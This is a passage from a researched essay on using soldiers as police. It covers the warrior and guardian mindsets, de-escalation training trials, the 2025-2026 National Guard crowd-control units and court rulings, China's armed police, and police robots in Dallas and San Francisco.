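People who support military patrols are often comparing soldiers with police they distrust. Pion-Berlin and Carreras found that the public regards the armed forces as better trained and more respectful of human rights than the police. One community leader in Cali who backed the patrols explained, "I live in fear of the police." Only two of the 49 leaders interviewed opposed the patrols, and both opposed police patrols too.

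The Cali patrols did not reduce crime, but they made soldiers more popular. Blair and colleagues gave residents a hotline number for requesting more patrols, and messages came from patrolled blocks nearly three times as often as from comparison blocks, though the numbers were tiny. Residents of patrolled blocks were also 4.8 percentage points more likely to say that high crime could justify a military coup, bringing the share to about half. The patrols may have created some of the demand for soldiers, if they led to more police abuse and residents blamed only the police.

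This fits poorly with the claim that troops' poor performance holds leaders back from using them. Cali's officials expected the patrols to work, and residents could not have seen for themselves that crime was unchanged. Everyone can see troops firing into a crowd, but a patrol that achieves nothing can still look like government action. In Mexico, years of complaints against the army did not stop its role from growing. *How Mexico Locked In Its Militarized Police State* (Ivey, 2026) describes a 2024 constitutional reform that formally put the National Guard, a federal police force, under military control.

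## Warrior and guardian: can a combat outlook be trained in or out?

The studies of Cali and Mexico compare soldiers with police as though the two forces think differently, but many American critics complain that police officers have come to think like soldiers. An officer with a warrior mindset sees the job as a fight against dangerous enemies, while one with a guardian mindset sees it as protecting and working with the public. If training can move police officers from the first mindset to the second, it might do the same for combat troops.

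### The case against warrior training

In *Principled Policing* (2016), the law professor Seth Stoughton described the warrior ideal, in which American police take great pride, as a mixture of honor, duty, resolve and a willingness to use violence in a just cause. He objected that it also encourages officers to see themselves as soldiers on a front line, holding off chaos. He thought this made them distrustful and sometimes aggressive, which put them and the public at needless risk. He expected little from new equipment, or from training in de-escalation (calming an encounter to reduce or avoid the use of force), unless departments also changed how officers saw the job. He strongly preferred the word "guardian" but thought the label mattered little if the results were the same.

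*From Warriors to Guardians* (Rahr and Rice, 2015) traced the warrior outlook to the police academy. Sue Rahr, a former county sheriff, took over Washington State's academy in 2012, and the article describes how it trained recruits before then. From the first day, instructors berated them for failing drills that nobody could complete. Recruits had to stay silent when they met staff, and they did push-ups or extra laps for breaking minor rules. They heard many stories about officers killed on duty, in classrooms decorated with skulls and crossbones. Rahr and Rice argued that this taught recruits how people with power treat people without it, and that some of them later treated suspects and residents with the same disdain.

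Rahr and Rice also thought that boot camp prepared recruits for the wrong job. A soldier on a battlefield acts on a superior's orders, whereas a patrol officer usually has no supervisor nearby and must decide alone. The contrast is a little too sharp, since General Delk credited the California Guard's restraint in 1992 to sergeants who had learned to make decisions for themselves. The contrast fits the Marines at the Compton house better. Rahr and Rice wanted to keep the training in weapons and physical tactics but spend much more time on communication, and Washington's recruits now have to show communication skills in mock scenes.

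Police academies run like boot camps may be less common than critics suggest. A 2018 census found that only 22.5 percent of American academies leaned toward stress-oriented training, while another 52.3 percent balanced it with other methods. *Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) cites this census but describes about three quarters of academies as relying mainly on stress-oriented training. Academies of all kinds still spend many more hours on firearms and defensive tactics than on talking to people.

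In 2015 President Barack Obama's Task Force on 21st Century Policing called on police to move from a warrior to a guardian mindset. The evidence for this change was thin. Bussey, Nix and colleagues (2026), in *The Relationship between Warrior and Guardian Mindsets and Support for Police Reform*, noted that the task force relied partly on an untested belief that guardian officers would be more open to reform. The criminologist Cynthia Lum and her colleagues had already reviewed the research behind the task force's recommendations and found that in most cases little was known about how police training affected officers' attitudes or conduct.

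### The defense of the warrior

Writers in police magazines, among them Dan Marcou and Jim Glennon, objected within months. Their side argues that an officer who answers a call about a mass shooting has to go toward the gunfire, and that one who hesitates when a suspect draws a weapon may die. Bussey and colleagues, who favor the guardian mindset, accepted that such readiness saves lives in a country with tens of thousands of gun assaults and homicides a year. Some critics of de-escalation add that it slows officers down, which makes them more likely to get hurt.

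Stoughton replied that attackers killed an average of almost 115 American officers a year in the 1970s and about 50 a year between 2006 and 2015. Firearm assaults on officers also fell by about a third between the decade after 1985 and the decade after 2005. A defender of the warrior outlook could argue that officers became safer because academies taught them to expect an attack. The figures can't establish that training was the cause, because violent crime also fell over much of the same period, but they are evidence against the idea that police are losing a war.

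The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Marcou and Glennon argued that officers need the capacity to be both warriors and guardians, and Stoughton strongly agreed. They still disagree about which outlook officers should start with. Bussey and colleagues want officers to act as guardians by default and as warriors only when they must. Judging when to switch is hard under stress. Some of the paratroopers in Derry switched at the wrong moment, when they mistook echoes for an attack.

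### What officers say about the job

People argued for years about warrior and guardian policing before anyone tested whether the two mindsets existed. McLean and his colleagues wrote nine statements for officers to rate, as he described in *Is there any evidence concerning the warrior/guardian debate in policing?* Three expressed the warrior view, for example that an officer's primary responsibility is to fight crime. Six expressed the guardian view, for example that officers should have contact with the public outside enforcement.

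The researchers gave the survey to two American police departments. They analyzed one department's answers with exploratory factor analysis, which identifies statements that people tend to answer alike, without fixing the groups in advance. The answers fell into two groups that matched the warrior and guardian statements, and the pattern held when the researchers checked it against the other department's answers. The two scores were correlated, though, and McLean concluded that one officer can hold both views, as defenders of the warrior outlook maintain.

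Officers also answered questions about a hypothetical call about a suspicious person. Those with higher warrior scores put more weight on physical control, such as making the person stop walking away. They were also more tolerant of misconduct, such as using force on someone for being disrespectful. Those with higher guardian scores cared more about communication. McLean called the evidence that the mindsets exist fairly strong but wrote that the survey did not establish causality. The statement about fighting crime is also much milder than the outlook that worries critics, because an officer can put crime first without seeing a neighborhood as enemy territory.

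Similar differences appear among recruits. In *Examining the Effect of Warrior and Guardian Mindsets on Attitudes* (2025), recruits from several American agencies viewed force more favorably if they had a warrior mindset and less favorably if they had a guardian mindset. Recruits have little street experience, so they probably picked up these attitudes in the academy or had them before they joined. The pattern is less consistent among serving officers. In an earlier study that Bussey and colleagues cite, officers with higher guardian scores chose less force in a written scenario, but warrior scores made no difference.

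Bussey and colleagues tested the task force's belief about reform by emailing a survey to the 2,387 officers of the Boulder, Chattanooga and Charlotte-Mecklenburg police departments. Of these, 263 (11 percent) responded, and the researchers used the 217 complete responses in their main analysis. On five-point scales, each extra point of guardian mindset was associated with rating training 0.37 points more important and supporting reforms about half a point more. Each extra point of warrior mindset was associated with 0.15 points less support for reforms.

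However, a warrior mindset made no difference to how officers rated training, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to retrain soldiers. About nine in ten officers thought de-escalation training was important, but only 16 percent considered more civilian oversight reasonable. A single survey can't establish whether a guardian outlook makes officers welcome training or earlier training gave them that outlook. Officers who dislike the subject may also have ignored the emailed survey, which could bias the results.

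### Veterans in the police

Researchers can look for signs of military training in how American police officers behave, which matters more than their attitudes. About 19 percent of police officers are veterans, compared with 6 percent of the population, according to The Marshall Project's *Police With Military Experience More Likely to Shoot* (2018).

The best-known comparison of veteran and non-veteran officers, *Does military veteran status and deployment history impact officer involved shootings?* (2019), used ten years of records on 516 Dallas officers, some of whom had been in a shooting. Nearly a third of the officers who had been in a shooting were veterans, compared with 16 percent of those who had not. After adjusting for other characteristics, the study found that veterans who had never deployed were 1.94 times as likely as non-veterans to have been in a shooting, and veterans who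 had deployed were 2.9 times as likely.

The study is weak evidence that war makes people quicker to shoot. Only 10 percent of the deployed officers had gone to Iraq or Afghanistan after 2001, and the researchers could not tell who had seen combat. *With a broad brush* (Cartwright and Morgan, 2021), a published reply, objected that the study had left out factors that might explain its results, though it did not call the results incorrect. An officer's assignment could be one such factor. Officers in tactical units or violent districts have many more occasions to shoot than officers at desks, and veterans may seek out such posts.

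Other evidence is mixed. Pew Research Center's *A closer look at police officers who have fired their weapon* (2017) found that veterans were more likely than other officers to say they had fired on duty. The Marshall Project's *When Warriors Put on the Badge* (2017) found that veterans in Boston and Miami were more likely to face complaints about force. But it reported "no conclusive answer" to whether veterans resort to force sooner, because official records were so poor.

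*An exploration of use of force among law enforcement officers* (2024) also found mixed results in Dallas police reports from 2020. Officers with military service did not have significantly higher odds of using force overall, though on another measure their risk was about 35 percent higher. Army veterans did have higher odds, but used less force in each incident. Marine Corps veterans displayed their weapons less often.

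Only one of these studies, *Military experience among police officers* (Gau, Brooke and colleagues, 2021), asked about outlook directly. It surveyed a large urban department and found that military service had almost no effect on how dangerous officers thought the community was or how suspicious they were of citizens. Veterans saw slightly less danger in their work. If veterans do shoot more often, a fearful or hostile view of the public is probably not the reason. They may be more at ease with guns, or people who enlist may differ from those who do not.

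Veterans who become police officers also differ greatly from an infantry company sent into a city on a few days' notice. They chose to leave the military and apply for police work, a department accepted them, and they went through an academy, which takes five months in Washington State. The studies can show only how much of a military outlook remains after this selection and training, and it seems to be little.

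### Trials of de-escalation training

Randomized trials are better evidence of what training can change, but until recently there were none of police training. A 2020 review found 64 evaluations of de-escalation training, mostly in nursing and psychiatry and none involving police. The first strong evidence came from Louisville, Kentucky, where the police department put 1,049 officers through a course called ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics) in 2019.

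CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training* describes a course of lectures, videos and acted scenarios that took two eight-hour days. It taught officers to recognize a person in crisis, listen, keep their distance and pause before acting. Researchers sorted nine patrol divisions into three groups and randomly chose the order in which the groups took the course. Officers who had not yet taken it served as the comparison. The number of people against whom officers used force fell by about 28 percent, from a baseline of 458 in 2018. Injuries to the public fell by 26 percent and injuries to officers by 36 percent.

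Researchers have since run trials in other cities, with results that mostly agree:

| Place | Officers trained | Length of course | Effect on use of force | Effect on injuries to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | 1,049 | 16 hours | 28% fewer people subjected to force | 26% fewer |
| Chicago | 2,070 | 16 hours | 23% lower | not measured |
| Indianapolis | 1,563 | 8 hours | 20% fewer people subjected to force | 25% fewer |
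| Avon and Somerset, England | 1,843 | 2 days | 8% to 11% lower chance of using force in a given week | about a third fewer |
| Virginia Beach | 294 | 11 hours | no reduction | not measured |

The Chicago figures come from Engel and Cherkauskas, and the Indianapolis figures from *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025). Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues ran the English trial, described in *The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police* (2024), and the trial's injury figure comes from King's College London's *Reducing Police Use of Force*. A smaller trial in Tempe, Arizona, compared 109 officers who took a ten-hour course with 107 who did not (CNA, *The Design, Delivery, and Evaluation of Police De-escalation Training*, 2024). The trained officers were 58 percent less likely to injure members of the public (National Policing Institute, *Slowing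 It Down*).

These results weaken the claim that de-escalation endangers officers. Injuries to officers fell in Louisville and Chicago and did not rise significantly in Indianapolis or England. However, few of these encounters involved gunfire, and the Louisville course covered only people who were unarmed or had a weapon other than a gun. The trials therefore provide little evidence about gunfights, which are the main concern of those who defend the warrior outlook.

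The main exception is Virginia Beach, where body-camera footage showed that trained officers communicated better, but they used force as often as before (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026, *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication*). Nix suggested in a blog post, *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?*, that force is rare and depends on much besides an officer's manner, including the person's behavior, the type of call and the department's policies. The trial may also have been too small to detect a fall like Louisville's.

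In Indianapolis, officers' attitudes improved immediately after the course. Many of those gains later faded, but use of force fell. Officers were more likely to keep using the skills when their supervisors and colleagues supported them. The course seems to have changed how officers acted without a lasting change in their outlook, whereas training an AI model on a narrow task can sometimes change how it behaves far outside that task.

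The English course replaced training much closer to military drill, in which instructors used repetition to make officers' physical techniques automatic. The new course put officers through five acted situations, such as a street fight or a stop and search, and made them judge whether to use force at all. English police seldom carry guns, so the officers had less to unlearn than an infantryman would.

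The trials provide little evidence of how long the effects last. Every Louisville division had finished the course by late November 2019, which left the researchers no untrained officers for comparison. A lower average also doesn't rule out a disaster. In March 2020, while the researchers were still collecting data, Louisville officers shot and killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her apartment. Anyone who sends soldiers into a city has to worry more about such an event than about the average.

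### From police officers to soldiers

A soldier might learn some of these habits in two days, but the trials involved police officers who already knew how to make an arrest and were used to talking to strangers. The courses mostly covered dealing with one person in distress. Nobody has tested whether slowing down and keeping a distance helps a platoon facing a thousand shouting people, though it might have helped Canterbury's men at Kent State.

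Soldiers may keep new habits better than police because their squads have a sergeant with them. Patrol officers mostly work unsupervised, which is why Rahr and Rice wanted them to exercise their own judgment. If supervisors sustained the training in Indianapolis, sergeants could probably do so at least as well. This advantage disappears when commanders want something else, as Wilford did in Derry, or when soldiers get out of sight, as four of his men did in Glenfada Park.

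Changing the rules can also change conduct without changing outlook. Engel and Cherkauskas summarize research since the 1970s in which police departments that adopted stricter limits on force generally had far fewer shootings, with no loss of safety for officers. Departments that make officers report each time they point a gun also have fewer shootings. An army can issue such rules quickly. Many of the paratroopers on Bloody Sunday broke their rules, but Ohio's guardsmen at Kent State were obeying their state's plan when they loaded their rifles.

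It is unknown whether years of training would turn soldiers into guardians. McLean listed it as an open question whether the mindsets can be taught at all, and no study here followed the same people for years. The closest example of such long training is the British Army's preparation for Northern Ireland, which lasted months, and those soldiers still expected an attack.

The remaining option is to select people who already have a suitable outlook. Police departments can look for guardians when they recruit, and Bussey and colleagues worry that militaristic recruitment videos may attract people who like the idea of being warriors. An army could hardly recruit guardians, because it needs people who will fight, but it can choose which soldiers to send, such as military police or guardsmen who work as police officers in civilian life. There are not many such guardsmen, though, and calling them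 up during a riot takes them away from police departments that need them.

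## The National Guard's crowd-control units, 2025 and 2026

Guardsmen who already work as police could supply only a small force, so a government that wants large numbers has to train other soldiers for crowd control. The Pentagon began doing this across the United States in October 2025, after President Trump signed an executive order in August that was officially about crime in Washington, D.C. According to ABC News's *States to have rapid-response National Guard units for civil disturbances* (2025), he wanted every state's Guard to have troops ready at short notice for "quelling civil disturbances and ensuring the public safety and order".

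### What the states had to do

The order led to two forces, which many early reports treated as one. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon readies National Guard ‘reaction force’ to respond to protests* distinguishes 23,500 guardsmen spread across the states from a federal "quick reaction force" of 200. Axios' *Pentagon developing National Guard quick reaction force for civil unrest* (2025) reports that Major General Ronald Burkett, director of operations at the National Guard Bureau, signed a memo on 8 October requiring the quick reaction force to be operational by 1 January 2026.

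The state forces, called National Guard Response Forces, had until 1 April. In the National Guard Bureau's *National Guard Response Force Implementation*, Burkett required about a quarter of each force to be ready to deploy within 8 hours, half within 12 and everyone within 24. He capped each force at 500 people or a tenth of the state's authorized Guard strength, whichever was smaller, so Delaware needed only 250, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. The District of Columbia has a separate arrangement.

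The timetable looks like a response to Los Angeles in 1992, when the first guardsmen reached the streets 17 hours after the governor called them out. Half of a new force should be available within that time. The Bureau promised each state crowd-control gear for only half of its force, up to 250 sets, so a full force of 500 would have one set for every two soldiers unless the state had more in storage.

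Each state also got five extra training days. The general who heads the state's Guard chooses the people or units and certifies the force every year. The basic level covers crowd management, de-escalation, handheld radios, "domestic civil disturbance training", formations, batons and shields, and graduated responses. An intermediate level adds Tasers and pepper spray, which only instructors from a military course on nonlethal weapons may teach.

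If a state divided five eight-hour days evenly among the eight subjects, each would get five hours. Louisville's police, who already dealt with angry people as part of their job, spent 16 hours on de-escalation alone. The 40-hour total is also not far above the 33 hours a year the Army required of guardsmen from early 1968, before Kent State. The new soldiers have better equipment and much stricter rules on shooting than the Ohio guardsmen had, but the extra days of training are a modest change by themselves.

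None of the eight subjects explicitly covers working with police officers, the skill the Marines lacked in Compton in 1992, though the item on civil disturbances may include it. Formations, which the troops in Los Angeles practiced for hours and hardly used, have their own heading.

### Whether the forces are ready, and whether anyone has used them

At least some states met the deadline. Soldiers of Michigan's 246th Transportation Battalion passed a multi-day test at Camp Grayling on 13 March (Kennedy 2026, *Michigan Guard Battalion Certified for National Guard Response Force Mission*). They are logistics troops, so Michigan gave at least part of the job to soldiers who are neither combat troops nor military police. Hawaii's Guard also said it was modernizing its force. States report their readiness every month through an internal Pentagon system, so the public can't easily tell whether all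 53 states and territories were ready on 1 April. There is even less public information about the 200-member federal force.

No public account seems to describe a governor or the president sending either force against a crowd, which is the only test that would show whether the course works. The Guard troops who patrolled American cities in 2025 and 2026 were mostly there for other reasons and under other orders.

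### The administration's reasons and the warning of escalation

Officials presented the units as an improvement to existing forces. One told CNN that "we're already doing it" and that the memo was only updated guidance, according to KION, a California station. State response forces have existed for more than 20 years, and a Hawaii Guard trainer quoted in DVIDS's *Hawaii National Guard modernizes its National Guard Response Force* said the funding was the new part. Michigan's officers emphasized the 2025 ice storm, when guardsmen cleared roads and helped stranded residents.

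Guard units don't need batons to respond to an ice storm, however. An unnamed Pentagon official told *The Washington Post* that the department was revising its plans to guarantee that the forces could help police in "quelling civil disturbances" (Reason's *Militarization of Police* (2025)). Janessa Goldbeck, a Marine veteran who runs the Vet Voice Foundation, saw the memo as the president's attempt to normalize such a national force. Officials also differ on whom the units serve. Kennedy wrote that they would respond under their governors' command, while the Hawaii Guard described them as available to governors, Congress and the president.

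Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, published the fullest warning in June 2026, a report in which Angeloni and Tremitiere argued that sending soldiers to do police work often escalates unrest because their military training makes them more likely to use too much force. They pointed to Detroit in 1967, where Michigan guardsmen first had orders to shoot anyone seen looting and then, once President Lyndon Johnson took command of them, orders to use minimum force. Guardsmen killed at least eleven civilians. The Kerner Commission, which Johnson appointed to study that summer's riots, concluded that "controlling a civil disorder is not warfare".

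Detroit supports the warning only in part. Much of what went wrong there came from confused orders and a lack of riot training, and the 2025 memo provides for such training. If the warning rests on poor preparation, the new units should make each deployment somewhat safer. They could still do more harm overall if having them leads officials to send troops more often, as some did after Detroit.

Angeloni and Tremitiere also quote the opposite concern. Charles Dunlap, then an Air Force colonel, wrote in 1999 that soldiers could learn to suppress their combat instincts, but that turning them into effective policemen would wear away the ethos that makes them succeed in battle. Five days a year is unlikely to wear away that ethos or to give a soldier the outlook of a policeman.

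### Seven cities

Trump had sent troops to two cities before the states began training anyone. The table covers the main places where he or a governor sent troops, or prepared to send them, in 2025 and 2026.

| City | Troops | Who wanted them there | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 4,000 guardsmen and 700 Marines, from June 2025 | The president, against the governor's wishes | Down to about 300 guardsmen by December 2025, then ended |
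| Washington | 800 guardsmen at first, 5,148 in July 2026 | The president | Continues, with an end date of January 2029 |
| Chicago | Guardsmen under federal command | The president, against the governor's wishes | The Supreme Court blocked it in December 2025 |
| Portland, Oregon | Guardsmen under federal command | The president, against the governor's wishes | A judge blocked it, and Trump dropped the plan, at least for a time, on 31 December 2025 |
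| Memphis | Guardsmen under state command | The governor, with federal money | Continued into 2026 |
| New Orleans | Up to 350 Louisiana guardsmen | The governor, with federal money | Ended in August 2026 after eight months |
| Minneapolis | 1,500 active-duty soldiers on standby | The president | Never sent |

The Pentagon ordered Marines to Los Angeles to help the Guard respond to protests against immigration raids (Sullivan, 2025, *700 Marines deployed to LA to respond to immigration protests*). The police did most of the crowd control. Mayor Karen Bass said the guardsmen were guarding federal buildings and had played no part in quelling street violence. US Northern Command, the headquarters for military operations at home, acknowledged that soldiers had accompanied ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, on raids, but maintained that they did no law enforcement (Immigration Policy Tracking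 Project, *President Trump federalizes National Guard to protect ICE and federal personnel*).

The troops guarded buildings, a job infantrymen also did well in 1992. They served more as a symbol and a reserve than as a riot force, so their calm record is little evidence of how they would have managed a hostile crowd alone. The Los Angeles police chief thought their presence made it harder to handle the protests safely.

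Police training does not guarantee restraint. In Minneapolis, federal agents killed two American citizens during an immigration crackdown, and mass protests followed, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *National Guard troops were quietly withdrawn from some US cities*. In January 2026 the Pentagon told the active-duty soldiers to prepare, but the administration, facing criticism from some Republicans and others, reduced the number of immigration officers instead. The reported reasons do not include the troops' lack of police skills.

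### What the troops did in Washington

The Washington deployment has been the longest of these, and the soldiers' role has grown most there. In August 2025 a Pentagon spokeswoman listed their tasks as guarding monuments, community safety patrols, protecting federal buildings and officers, traffic control and "area beautification" (Defense One's *Troops in DC to help with ‘monument security,’ ‘area beautification’* (2025)). Their weapons then stayed in the armory. By July 2026, the US Marshals Service had deputized the out-of-state guardsmen as special police, and each had a firearm (WNYC's *Minnesota is pulling troops early from D.C., as pressure grows on Michigan*).

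On 29 October 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, authorized up to 60 marked patrol cars, along with Humvees and boats. *Hegseth adds more Humvees, patrol cards and boats to DC Guard mission* (Nieberg, 2026) describes the limits Hegseth set. Guardsmen still may not make arrests, although they may detain someone briefly until police arrive. They must be clearly distinguishable from civilian police. They may not use helicopters or fire their weapons from the boats, and they may not carry bayonets, which Ohio guardsmen had at Kent State.

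The troops have done little police work. According to McDowell News' *SHOW OF FORCE*, Reuters reporters found that only about 1.3 percent of the criminal cases filed in the city's main court since the troops arrived mentioned them. The soldiers mostly walk around tourist areas, stations and the baseball stadium. This fits Gonzalez's finding that any reduction in crime came mainly from the soldiers being visible. It also means they have had few chances to make the mistakes critics predicted.

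They have faced serious violence twice. In November 2025 a gunman attacked two guardsmen near the White House and killed one of them. On 18 October 2026 seven or eight guardsmen in a parked van saw a fight start on a sidewalk and went to break it up. According to the police chief, as reported in Nieberg (2026), *National Guardsman shot while breaking up fight in DC*, one of the people involved drew a gun and began shooting. The guardsmen ordered him to put it down, and three of them fired only when he pointed it at them. They hit him in the abdomen, and one soldier was shot in the leg.

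If that account is right, the soldiers followed the rules for the use of force, and the rest of the group held its fire. The situation was also much clearer than any at Kent State or in Derry, because one armed man was in plain view. Public reports of the 2025 and 2026 deployments do not seem to include any case of troops firing on protesters. But the ACLU of DC, a civil liberties group, says in *Holding the National Guard Accountable* (2026) that it has defended people whose rights guardsmen violated, so the small number of shootings does not show that abuses were rare.

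### What the courts decided

Judges limited these deployments far more than doubts about the soldiers' abilities did. In Los Angeles, Trump relied on a law that lets the president take over a state's Guard in case of invasion, rebellion, or inability to execute federal law "with the regular forces". Judge Charles Breyer ruled against him within days, but an appeals court let the deployment continue. In September 2025 Breyer ruled separately that using the Guard and the Marines for law enforcement had broken the Posse Comitatus Act. The appeals court paused that ruling two days later, according to States United's *Backgrounder*, and it was still on hold that December.

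In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let the Chicago deployment go ahead and read "regular forces" as probably meaning the full-time military. On that reading, a president can use this statute to take over the Guard only where he could lawfully use the Army to enforce the law and the Army would not be enough. Trump soon gave up the deployments in Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, at least temporarily.

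On 23 October 2026, long after the soldiers had left, the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that the federal takeover of California's Guard had probably been illegal. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, valued the decision because the court treated such orders as open to review, gave the president only limited deference, and defined "rebellion" narrowly. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History*, agreed with the result but objected that the judges had called their approach "highly deferential", meaning that they gave great weight to the president's view of the facts. He argued that the history of these laws weighs against such deference.

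Their disagreement will matter most if a president invokes the Insurrection Act, which the rulings did not affect. The act would remove the legal bar to using soldiers as police, and it would be more useful to a president who had riot units already trained and equipped with shields.

Washington is legally different because the president always commands the city's Guard. Judge Jia Cobb ruled in November 2025 that Trump could not use it to fight crime as he saw fit or bring in other states' troops for that purpose. An appeals court suspended her ruling, and at a hearing on 14 October 2026 its judges asked the government whether the president's power had any limits (Arab News' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump’s DC National Guard deployment* (2026)). The court does not seem to have ruled yet, and the troops are still in the city.

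### Did unfitness ever hold a president back?

In 1997 a Marine corporal on an anti-drug patrol near the Mexican border shot dead a Texas teenager he had mistaken for a threat. The Pentagon responded by suspending such patrols, according to Angeloni and Tremitiere. The suspension was temporary, and presidents of both parties have since sent troops to the border, though mostly in supporting roles.

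The June 2020 dispute is harder to interpret. After a Minneapolis policeman murdered George Floyd, a Black man, protests spread across the country, with looting and arson in some cities. Trump threatened to send the military into states that failed to restore order, and wanted 10,000 active-duty troops in Washington. The Army moved about 1,600 soldiers, including paratroopers and military police, to bases near the capital. Mark Esper, the defense secretary, General Milley and Attorney General William Barr all resisted deploying them.

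On 3 June Esper, who would have relayed the order, said publicly that he opposed invoking the Insurrection Act. He wanted active-duty troops in a law enforcement role only as a last resort. He argued from fitness for the job, calling the National Guard "best suited" to helping civil authorities in such a situation. The paratroopers went home without entering the city.

But Esper was choosing between two kinds of soldier. More than 5,000 guardsmen, most from units with military rather than police missions, went onto Washington's streets that week. On the night of 1 June, one of the Guard's medical helicopters hovered low over demonstrators and battered them with wind from its rotors. If combat troops' unfitness for handling crowds restrained anyone in 2020, it only changed which troops were sent.

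The concern that combat troops are unsuited to handling crowds seems to have weighed more on Trump's advisers than on Trump. Esper, his defense secretary in 2020, later wrote in his memoir that Trump had asked whether soldiers could shoot protesters in the legs. In 2025 Trump had a different defense secretary, and the Marines went to Los Angeles with about 20 hours of crowd training. So the restraint in 2020 depended heavily on who held the office. An adviser who objects only that the troops are unsuited can no longer make that objection once they have passed a course. Milley's reasons, the Constitution and keeping the military out of politics, would still apply.

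The August 2025 order might suggest that someone in the administration thought the Guard was not good enough at crowd control, yet the administration had already sent guardsmen to two cities. Officials acted as though they could correct poor preparation while the troops were on the street, and their remedy was modest compared with the months the British Army spent preparing a battalion for Belfast.

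### What Americans expect of soldiers

Voters can also make a leader cautious if they expect soldiers to do badly. In a survey experiment published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2024, Jessica Blankshain, Lindsay Cohn and Danielle Lupton examined how Americans see different forces that use coercion at home. Angeloni and Tremitiere quote the study's conclusion that participants did not think military forces "an appropriate substitute for police forces", although people broadly trusted the military and had concerns about police tactics. The study found that the public started out doubting that using soldiers this way was either appropriate or effective.

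This differs from Latin America, where large majorities have supported using soldiers to fight crime. Americans may distrust their police less, or have less experience of soldiers on patrol. Better training might remove doubts about the Guard's effectiveness, but probably not doubts about whether using it is appropriate. In Cali, residents who saw army patrols wanted more of them, though the patrols had not reduced crime.

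The experiment measured public opinion but not its effect on presidents. Criticism seems to have mattered in Minneapolis, but Trump extended the Washington deployment to the end of his term despite the polls. A president may also want soldiers in the streets even if he expects the public to dislike them, for example to show resolve to supporters.

### China's purpose-built force

China's leaders faced the problem on a much larger scale. In 1982 they had created the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary internal security force, largely out of army units. When students and workers filled central Beijing in the spring of 1989, the force had little riot equipment or training and could not clear them. The government declared martial law on 20 May and sent in the army, but crowds surrounded the first columns and stopped them.

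On the night of 3 June the army tried again with rifles and armored vehicles, and soldiers shot their way through residential streets to Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand. Chinese officials later blamed the live fire partly on a lack of tear gas and rubber bullets. The army had been built to fight the Soviet Union and did have almost no non-lethal equipment, but the explanation was partly an excuse, since the leaders had ordered the square cleared whatever the resistance.

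The army's unfitness for crowd control did not stop China's leaders from sending it in 1989, but it did affect what they built afterwards. They gave the People's Armed Police riot units and less-lethal weapons, and in the later 1990s they moved about fourteen army divisions into it. In 2006 the government put its strength at 660,000. This force and the ordinary police led the suppression of unrest in Tibet in 2008 and Xinjiang in 2009. The lesson of 1989 only partly explains the growth, because moving soldiers into the armed police also let the leaders shrink the army without dismissing them.

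China's armed police may also have eased a second worry, that troops will refuse orders. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the army's elite 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing, and a military court sent him to prison. His troops were able to go, and went under other officers. Someone who joins the armed police knows that the job may involve facing Chinese crowds, and commanders can select and promote people with that in mind. The American course offers nothing comparable. A Michigan guardsman who has passed it can handle a shield better, but may still refuse to use it against people from his own state.

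## Armed machines given a new role: Dallas, San Francisco and Hebron

Michigan's guardsmen needed a five-day course to take on crowd control. The argument that AI removes the informal barrier depends on armed machines being able to take on new roles much faster. Police forces and armies have already tried giving machines new roles, and each time they had to change some combination of the payload (what the machine carries), the software, the operator and the official permission to use the machine.

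News coverage of these machines often confuses remote control with autonomy. A person steers a remote-controlled weapon and decides when it fires. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Sinclair (2018) also distinguishes a semi-autonomous category in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, an article on police robots. For example, software in a semi-autonomous gun might keep the barrel pointed at a moving person while a soldier decides whom to shoot.

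### A bomb robot in Dallas

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, killed five police officers during a rally in downtown Dallas and wounded nine other people. Police cornered him and tried to negotiate. A little over two hours after the main gun battle, according to Sinclair, they attached a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it in and detonated the charge, killing him. *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb* (Silverman, 2016), a journalist's request for the police files, identified the robot as a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1.

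The robot did its usual job of carrying something to a place too dangerous for an officer, and only the payload was different. People controlled both its movement and the explosion, and no software picked the target.

The police chief, David Brown, approved the use of the robot and said soon afterwards that he did so because negotiations had failed, according to KFYO's *Grand jury clears Dallas police in 2016 sniper shooting*. Outside review came much later, when Dallas prosecutors put the killing to a grand jury, as they must with every police shooting (CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*). In January 2018 the jurors declined to charge anyone. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) notes that the authorities had withheld the transcripts of the negotiations and the ballistic reports. Without them, outsiders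 could not easily judge whether Johnson was still an immediate threat when the explosive went off.

No American police force had killed anyone with a robot before Dallas. The case shows how fast a machine can change roles, since turning a harmless robot into a weapon took some explosive and a decision. The argument about AI depends on the opposite change, from a weapon to a machine that can police a crowd, which also requires judgment about when to use force and against whom.

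### A week in San Francisco

San Francisco's police wanted standing permission to do what Dallas police had improvised. The question became public because of AB 481, a 2021 California law that made police departments list their military equipment and explain its uses, according to Symon (2022), in *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots*. On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for deadly force in extreme circumstances. The police chief, William Scott, called this "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022).

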